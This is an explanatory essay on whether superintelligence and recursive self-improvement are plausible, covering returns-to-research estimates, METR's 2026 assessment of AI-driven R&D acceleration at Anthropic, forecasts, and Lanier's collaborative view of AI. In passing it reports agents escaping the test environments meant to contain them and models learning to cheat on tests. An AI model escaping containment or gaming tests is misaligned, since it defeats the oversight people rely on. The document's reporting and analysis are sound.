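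Aaronson and Pinker's argument over whether superintelligence is a coherent idea was partly about the word "coherent". Aaronson meant that people could recognise superintelligence if they saw it. Pinker agreed that they could, but said he meant that it was imaginary and corresponded to no actual phenomenon. Aaronson replied that this was a claim about what can be built, and asked why human brains, with all their biological constraints, should be anywhere near the limit. Pinker's better reply was that imagination is a bad guide to what engineers will find worth building. People in the 1960s expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are possible but extremely difficult to build and not much use.

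Factor studies can't settle the December 2025 dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun meant the whole range of possible tasks, most of which nobody has ever wanted to do, while every test in these studies measures something that interests people. Most of the tests also measure what a model can already do, whereas Hassabis was talking about what a brain could learn in principle. ARC comes closer to settling the dispute, but people still find its puzzles natural.

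*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), is the fullest recent defence of the critics' position. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Intelligence is more general if it covers more goals and environments, but they too find no single correct way to list and weigh these. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it works like ours and "strange" if it has a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

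Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make an image classifier give an absurd answer. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people just as predictably, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They treat a single bizarre failure as a blind spot, and they don't take a brilliant result on one task, even an IQ test, as evidence of wider ability. On this view, neither the Riemann proof nor the failed freelance projects can represent a model's overall ability.

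They write that a single scale throws away a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. The model scores limit this part of their argument, because the correlations among language models are mostly strong and a single number therefore loses less information than they imply. It still loses a lot when models are compared with people. Even among models, the choice of scale remains a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a scale that only ranks models correctly can't show whether progress is speeding up.

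Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think machines with superhuman strengths and some remaining weaknesses are much more likely than a superintelligence that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. They argue that people will probably stay ahead at something as long as machines are built differently from us. They may be right. A different design makes a different mix of strengths and weaknesses likely, but it doesn't ensure that any particular weakness will last. Bostrom's definition also allows for a few weaknesses. His argument depends on which abilities lag behind and whether a machine needs them to do AI research.

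## Does AI research speed itself up? Evidence since 2018

Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had measurements of how much progress a field makes with each doubling of research effort, but economists were already collecting them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues roughly estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, then compared this number with the progress in each field. In their best-known case, Moore's law, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity grew no faster than before.

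These figures are better evidence for Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly than the evidence he gave. They also gave critics of the intelligence explosion a number to cite.

### Chiang's compiler

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang restated the case against recursive self-improvement for general readers in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay published in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. He observed that plenty of people have IQs of 130 or 160, but none of them has found a way to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which he argued should be easier than building a mind smarter than their own. He also noted that scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm and still can't fully explain its behaviour.

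Both examples are about brains, which nobody designed or can rewrite. Software is much easier to change. The people who build language models are presumably no cleverer than they were in 2018, yet their models are much better.

Chiang's example from programming is better. A compiler is a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine, and a good compiler produces instructions that run fast. A good compiler can itself be slow if a bad compiler translated it. If it translates its own code, the new copy will be fast. But using the new copy to translate the code again improves nothing, because the compiler has already applied every trick it contains, and a programmer has to think of any new ones.

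This is true of any program with a fixed set of techniques. Good's machine was supposed to invent new ones, and the example doesn't show whether a program can do that. Chiang thought recursive self-improvement does happen, but in civilisation as a whole, through inventions such as writing and calculus. Chollet had said much the same.

### Thorstad's five arguments

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most careful philosophical statement of the slowdown argument. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and he gives five reasons to doubt it.

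Thorstad begins by arguing that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence. Chalmers had argued that even the modest gap between Turing and an average person makes a large difference to what each can design. Thorstad answers that an observation about the human range doesn't show that the same relation holds far beyond it. He is right, and in 2022, when he first circulated the paper, his opponents had little else to support their view.

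Next he cites Bloom and colleagues for the claim that good ideas get harder to find. Like Allen's complexity brake, this argument does not account for the growth in research effort once machines do the work.

His bottleneck argument is that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Kelly's criticism of thinkism was an example of this argument, since experiments take time no matter how fast a machine thinks.

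Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and chips that use more power are harder to cool. These limits are a good reason to expect hardware to improve more slowly, but a weaker reason to expect the same of software, which can get more out of the same chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so thinking can evidently use far less power than a data centre does.

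Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Neil Thompson and colleagues had found that in chess, Go and weather forecasting, steady gains in performance required exponential increases in computing power.

But steady gains in performance can have growing effects. Suppose a system gains one point of skill each time its computing power doubles, and each extra point doubles its research output. Its skill then grows more slowly than its computing power, as Thorstad says, but its research output grows in direct proportion to it. His argument also depends on how much research each point is worth, and he had no measurement of that.

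### The returns parameter

Bloom's method suggests a way to combine the growing difficulty of research with the growing effort. The returns parameter, $r$, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software doubles in efficiency when it does the same work with half the computing power. The parameter $r$ quantifies what Bostrom called recalcitrance.

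If $r$ is 0.5, the total effort has to double twice, to four times what it was, before software efficiency doubles once. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. Once AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the research that a given stock of computers can do. So each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. Here are the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

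| $r$ | Months for the first three doublings | Doublings completed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 2 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | the formula reaches infinity after 41 months |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4 | the formula reaches infinity after about 30 months |

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If $r$ is 0.5, software still improves by the same absolute amount each year.

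The effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold over about 43 years, or one doubling about every ten years. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about five times in ten years, so $r$ for chips is about 5, far above the threshold. If chips had been able to do all the work of designing and manufacturing their successors, Moore's law would have sped up, even though each doubling kept getting harder. The 18-fold rise, the most famous number in the slowdown argument, is therefore poor evidence for a slowdown. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy as a whole are much better evidence, because they imply an $r$ of only about a third.

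Two 2025 reports from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, tried to estimate $r$ for AI software, the value that matters here. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed estimates for several kinds of software, which fell on both sides of 1, and thought that $r$ was more likely than not to exceed 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6 at the time when AI takes over the research, with a middle estimate of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time.

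A range from 0.4 to 3.6 covers nearly everything the two sides have argued about. Estimating $r$ also requires long records of effort and efficiency, and AI companies publish little of either. Even so, the estimates are enough to show that neither side should be confident. Someone who is sure that self-improvement will die out has to explain why the true value lies near the bottom of the range.

### Computing power for experiments

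The main objection to these estimates is that testing ideas takes computing power, which an AI can't obtain just by thinking. If a company had 100 times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments, which economists describe with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Suppose labour and experiments start out equally important, computing power stays fixed, and only labour grows.

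| How well labour replaces computing power | Speed of research with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Badly ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |
| Moderately ($\sigma = 1$) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Well ($\sigma = 2$) | about 30 times | about 2,550 times |

In the top row, extra thinking can at most double the pace, however much is added. That limit would end any explosion driven by software alone, whatever the earlier value of $r$.

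Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data evidently can't settle the question, because the two models they fitted gave conflicting results. One indicated that labour and computing power replace each other well, while the other, which allowed for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest AI models, indicated that they hardly do so at all.

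Davidson replied to the objection in another Forethought report. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Better researchers can also learn more from small experiments and stop the bad ones early. These replies suggest that the limit is looser than the one in the top row of the table, but some findings hold only for very large models, and experiments on those models still need a lot of compute.

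### AlphaEvolve and the 3SUM problem

AI had meanwhile begun to improve parts of the systems used to train and run it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that AlphaEvolve improves algorithms for training those same models. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. It also found a way of assigning jobs to machines that recovered about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

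So Chiang's programmer no longer has to think of every trick. But if a 23% speed-up of the routine saves 1% of training time, the routine took up only about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%, which is a small example of Thorstad's bottleneck. To keep speeding up training, an AI has to find improvements in one part of the process after another.

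Dietterich had said that an explosion would need a system that keeps discovering structures that simplify hard computing problems. In October 2026, an AI made a discovery of this kind about two problems. One was 3SUM, which asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The other was all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take roughly $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers and roughly $n^3$ steps for a network of $n$ points. Computer scientists had found slight savings, but none that lowered either exponent. Many suspected that lowering them was impossible, and assumed so in proofs that other problems were hard too.

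In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Both results depend on a new algorithm for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams credit Anthropic's Claude with discovering it.

The difference is too small to notice in practice. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, even if the new method has no overhead. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about $10^{376}$ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The result therefore doesn't make AI training cheaper, and it isn't evidence about the value of $r$.

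The October result does count against the idea that machines can only polish what people have already worked out. Specialists had looked for this structure for decades, and many had concluded it wasn't there. A first improvement can also lead to larger ones. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent for multiplying matrices from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers brought it down to about 2.37, though with methods too cumbersome to use. Six weeks after the October result, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different fast method for 3SUM and extended it to versions of the problem with five or any larger odd number of terms.

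Dietterich's condition was that discoveries continue and that they occur in the areas where AI research needs them. A single theoretical breakthrough can't show that. Evidence about AI research as a whole has to come from inside the AI companies.

### How much of the work Claude does

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of AI tools in AI research. Some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see a change as mundane as the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Wide use of the tools would fit either view, because spreadsheets are widely used too.

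Anthropic has published more about this than most companies. In the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models.

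The rise over six months is more striking than the level. The share alone is a poor measure of how much faster research went. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work completely and not helped with the rest, people would have had 74% as much to do, and research would have gone at most about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude presumably helped with much of the rest too, and the work it led may have been easier than average.

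### METR's assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure the pace directly. For eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

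The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

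A faster rise in scores could have many causes. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of system, rather than to a feedback loop. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change at Anthropic. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed was 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

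The public can't check the guess of 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and it would make little sense if the evidence were unimpressive, but readers still have to take METR's word for what it saw. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable.

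The measurements also have limits. The index covers well-specified, easily scored tasks, and METR was unsure how well it reflects broader ability. Models already score near the maximum on many of the tests. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Although researchers reported early signs, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

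Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. In a document released in August, it said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

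Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If the two had contributed equally and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
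2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits this answer. But such self-reports are often too high, and the answer depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. The same square-root rule gives about 32 times for software, at least until ideas get harder to find.

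### Faster, self-sustaining or explosive

A doubled pace is compatible with very different futures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcomes that people often treat as the same.

Suppose a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI a better researcher, which leads to a further gain of 0.6%. That gain leads to another of 0.36%, then 0.22%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. The loop makes progress two and a half times as fast, but only while people or new computers keep supplying the initial 1% gains.

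Now suppose that each 1% gain leads to a further 1.1%. Each round is larger than the last, and progress speeds up even if the number of people and computers stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, a stricter sense than Good's. The formula gives that result only if the loop stays strong enough. If a shortage of experiments or data weakens the loop, the acceleration is temporary, and they call it a growth spurt, though even a spurt could take machines far beyond human ability before it ended.

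They then made a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, which implies an $r$ of 1. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency had added about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to make AI research 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. They estimated from engineers' reports that, since coding agents appeared, each point had raised research productivity by about 9%. The loop would have about 0.6 of the strength it needs, as in the first example, though they thought it was getting stronger.

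That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. They also list a newer estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough.

METR's result is also inconclusive. If Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch's, and labour sped up tenfold over a year in which the models gained 29 points, each point increased the speed of labour by about 8% on average. That is close to the earlier 9%, so the pace can double while the loop still depends on outside help. But 8% is only an average, and the latest points may have added much more than the first ones.

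In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help most here.

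Cunningham and colleagues also consider a feedback loop that involves only the abilities AI research needs. Software progress could then accelerate while machines improved much more slowly at work whose quality is hard to check. Benthall had made a similar point in 2017, and the gap between Claude's performance in mathematics and in freelance work provides some evidence for it.

### The forecasts of November 2026

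Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

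METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, there had been a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The group was right to change the model when this seemed to happen, but admitted that it had not worked out why the model had been wrong.

They used several methods, most of which pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself, so an error there would shift their dates in the same direction. Some methods simply extend a trend, which is risky because the trend is about a year old and the dispute is over whether it will continue.

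The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by early 2026 measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had been too optimistic about speed in 2025 and, by their own account, too pessimistic in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

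## Is AI an autonomous being or a product of human work? The dispute since 2022

Anthropic counted Claude as a worker when it estimated that Claude had led about a quarter of the company's research work in August 2026. Jaron Lanier would rather credit the many people whose writing and code went into the model. He has kept to this view since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, even after the arrival of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using a computer.

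In "There Is No A.I.", his best-known essay on the subject, published in *The New Yorker* on 20 April 2023, Lanier argues that people should treat a large model as a new form of social collaboration, not as a creature. He works at Microsoft, which lets him criticise the company as long as he does not speak for it. In an interview with UnHerd that May, he called such models "giant mash-ups of human creations". In December 2025, on the Beauty at Work podcast's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, he compared them to Wikipedia with a lot of statistics added.

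This is a milder claim than he made in 2014, when he spoke of AI "not actually existing". He now compares AI to a picture that can be seen as either birds or the fish between them. In his USC Annenberg essay *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier calls the two views equivalent "from a strict technical point of view". He recommends the collaborative one because he thinks it has better effects. It leads to better prompts, for instance, because users get clearer answers when they ask what has worked for other people than when they treat AI as an oracle. He also finds that talk of their own obsolescence depresses many undergraduates.

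These may be good reasons to talk about AI differently, but they don't count against Bostrom's argument. If both descriptions fit the same machine, it can do the same things whichever one we use. Similarly, a company's factory produces the same smoke whether we describe the company as a legal person or as a group of employees.

Lanier also told UnHerd that "doomerists" are not entirely wrong, and that people could "confuse ourselves into extinction" by trusting software too much. His example was the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software played a part in two crashes. He blamed the way Boeing sold and documented the software and trained pilots to use it, rather than the software's core capability. But the software's design was also dangerous, whether or not one thinks of software as a creature. It relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed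 the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that "super intelligence" was a better name for frontier AI. Sinha (2026) replied in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that such terms misdirect public concern and derail policy. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence of how capable frontier AI is.

### The car and the runner

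One of Lanier's arguments does concern capability. *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes him as calling the idea that AI could surpass human ability "silly because it's made of human abilities". He said that a car goes faster than any runner, but we don't say that the car has become a better runner.

He is right about the word "runner", but a messenger who delivers letters on foot can lose the job to a van whether or not anyone calls the van a runner. Bostrom's argument is about results of this kind.

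The other half of the argument also fails, because a system built from human abilities can surpass every human who contributed to it. Suppose ten specialists can each solve a different tenth of the problems in a field. A system that learned everything all ten know would solve ten times as many problems as any one specialist.

### Data dignity

Lanier's practical proposal is "data dignity". A model would show whose work most influenced an output, and those people would get credit and sometimes money. In the Inner Cosmos episode *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025), he imagined a chatbot that writes a Christmas card and then lists its top twelve sources. The user could ask it to replace one source with another.

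Influence is hard to measure. Suppose a customer pays $1 for a card that needs Mara's unusual drawing style and an ordinary photograph of a cat, which any of three photographers could have supplied. One method is to remove each person's work in turn and see how much value is lost. Mara gets the whole dollar because the card can't be made without her. Each photographer gets nothing because either of the other two could supply the photograph, even though the card needed one of them.

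The economist Lloyd Shapley found a fairer method in 1953. The contributors arrive in random order, the dollar goes to whoever's arrival makes the card possible, and each person's share is their average over all the orders. Mara makes the card possible unless she arrives first, so she gets three quarters of the dollar and the photographers share the rest.

| Photographers | Mara gets | Each photographer gets |
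|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 cents | about 8 cents |
| 1 million, acting separately | almost $1 | a trillionth of a dollar |
| 1 million, bargaining as one guild | 50 cents | 0.00005 cents |

Lanier accepts results like the one in the middle row. He said that a model would need a measure of both how influential and how interchangeable a contribution is, and that many payments would be much less than a nickel. He sees this as an advantage because it rewards people for making something new instead of another cat picture.

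But it is a problem for the translators he defended in 2014. Most of them, like the photographers, are individually easy to replace. In his *New Yorker* essay, he expected unions and guilds to bring in more contributors over time. In the example, forming a guild makes each photographer's share half a million times larger, though still tiny.

Tracing is partly feasible. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much individual training passages affected what a model wrote. The influence was spread over many passages, so a list of twelve would usually leave out most of it. *The AI Dividend* (2023) proposes instead that big technology companies pay into a fund that gives every American the same amount. It argues that tracing contributions would be "both challenging and invasive", and that paying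 by the word would encourage people to produce "endless drivel". But under data dignity, drivel would earn almost nothing because it is easy to replace. Lanier considers a universal basic income unstable, according to the Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*.

David Eagleman, the neuroscientist who hosts Inner Cosmos, asked why John Smith should be paid when a model's poem draws mostly on his work, since Smith's own poems drew on everything he had read. Lanier answered that we have to treat people as sources "on faith", because technology makes no sense unless it benefits somebody. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to pay. But if Smith can be an author despite his influences, a model's use of other people's work doesn't prove that it contributes nothing.

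### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest recent case against treating AI as a separate species. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They reject the view of AI as "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

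In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and getting those products adopted. Each stage has its own delays. When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to adapt to AI at a similar pace, limited by how fast people can change the way they work.

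Narayanan and Kapoor also separate a system's capability from its power to change the world. People decide what an AI system may do, so they can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Lanier similarly placed the danger of killer drones in the machinery rather than the program, but Narayanan and Kapoor develop the idea into a policy. They want societies to become resilient to many kinds of failure, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

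The adoption argument is convincing for hospitals but much weaker for AI research, because a company that builds a research tool can start using it the same day. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic grew very quickly in 2026. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a feedback loop inside a few companies, although it might delay the effects on everyone else.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since a technology can spread slowly and still do something no earlier one did. In the Substack version, oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the job market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

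Another critic, theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better. If a model lacks some ability, developers can pay people to record themselves doing the task and train the next model on the recordings. This method is plausible, but it may work less well for skills that take years to show results. The method also fits Lanier's description of AI as something built out of other people's work, but even a machine made entirely of human contributions could leave the contributors without jobs.

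Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on how large AI's effects may be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative and announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other topics. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

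### Working without step-by-step direction

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "autonomous", which can mean that a system works without step-by-step human direction, does not depend on human data, or has its own aims or experience.

Autonomous AI exists, if autonomy means working without step-by-step direction. In March 2025 METR published a study of the length of tasks AI agents could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best model succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly an hour, and the task length at which models succeeded half the time had been doubling about every seven months. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers also disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of the test environments meant to contain them.

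In his essay for USC Annenberg, Lanier writes that AI is useful to programmers because they can rely on what other people have already done "over and over". This explains routine code well, but it doesn't fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released in November 2026, because mathematicians had looked for one since 1859 without success.

An agent with this kind of autonomy still depends on people to choose its task, pay for its computing power and give it access to files and accounts. An employee who works for a week without instructions depends on an employer in similar ways, but the employer can't claim to have done the work. Describing an agent's work as a collaboration also doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do next.

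### Depending on human data

Lanier's argument is stronger on where the abilities come from. A language model begins by learning to predict text that people wrote. In *Sense of sentience*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) makes the same point to people who write to her believing that their chatbot is sentient. She tells them that they are looking at "an animated version of a giant library of human culture", which millions of other users share.

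A study of translation shows how easily people's contributions to AI are overlooked. Google had not trained its language model PaLM specifically to translate, but it translated well. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster (2023) found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences scattered through its training text. When they trained smaller models without such material, the models translated much worse. So nine years after Lanier's talk, a program that seemed to have picked up translation by itself had still learned partly from human translations. But the difference shrank as the models got larger, which suggests that bigger models depend less on ready-made translations.

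Reinforcement learning reduces the dependence further, because no person has to show the model how to solve a problem. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, although DeepSeek had given it no worked solutions at this stage.

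However, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on trillions of words, and the extra training may mostly have brought out abilities that model already had. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave several models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved as many problems as the specially trained ones, or more. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time, for example, has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the 5% to 80% makes the model far more useful, but the original model could already find the solution.

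That result supports Lanier, though it comes from the relatively modest training of early 2025 and may not hold for later systems. AI's dependence on human work also varies by field. Human examples and opinions still matter a great deal where no program can check the answer, as with a poem or a legal strategy.

Lanier has gone further and said that the models contain no ideas, only mash-ups. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a similar claim on a small scale in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could work out which pieces were on which squares from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. A board position is much simpler than an idea, but the network had formed a representation that nobody put into its training data.

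Reinforcement learning also weakens Lanier's plan to use data dignity for safety. He suggested that if somebody tricked a chatbot into giving bomb instructions disguised as a cake recipe, the list of sources would reveal the bomb. That could work when the danger comes from a document, but if a model discovers by trial and error how to cheat on a test, there may be no such document. The people most responsible are then those who designed the training, and a list of influential authors won't identify them.

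In recent interviews, Lanier argues that people will keep inventing things and so will always have new data to contribute. In Beauty at Work he called it "the great fallacy" to imagine that computers will become arbitrarily smart while people stand still. People surely won't stand still, but that doesn't guarantee they will keep up with computers. He also said that the opposite belief is horrible, but that isn't evidence that it is false.

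### Aims and experience

Being an effective agent does not settle whether a system has aims or experience of its own.

### Translators since 2014

Lanier predicted that translators would supply the data while the profits went to whoever ran the computers. Median pay gives this prediction little support. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median pay of interpreters and translators rose from about $44,000 in 2014 to about $59,000 in 2024, roughly in line with prices. But these figures leave out the self-employed, including many translators, and count interpreters, whose work in courts and hospitals is harder to automate.

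Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, looked at employment instead. They compared American regions with different uptake of Google Translate and found that translator employment grew more slowly where its use rose more. They estimated that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Comparing regions gives better evidence than the national average, though regions that took up the program quickly may have differed in other ways.

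Language models seem to have made things worse for translators. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36% of the translators who responded said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

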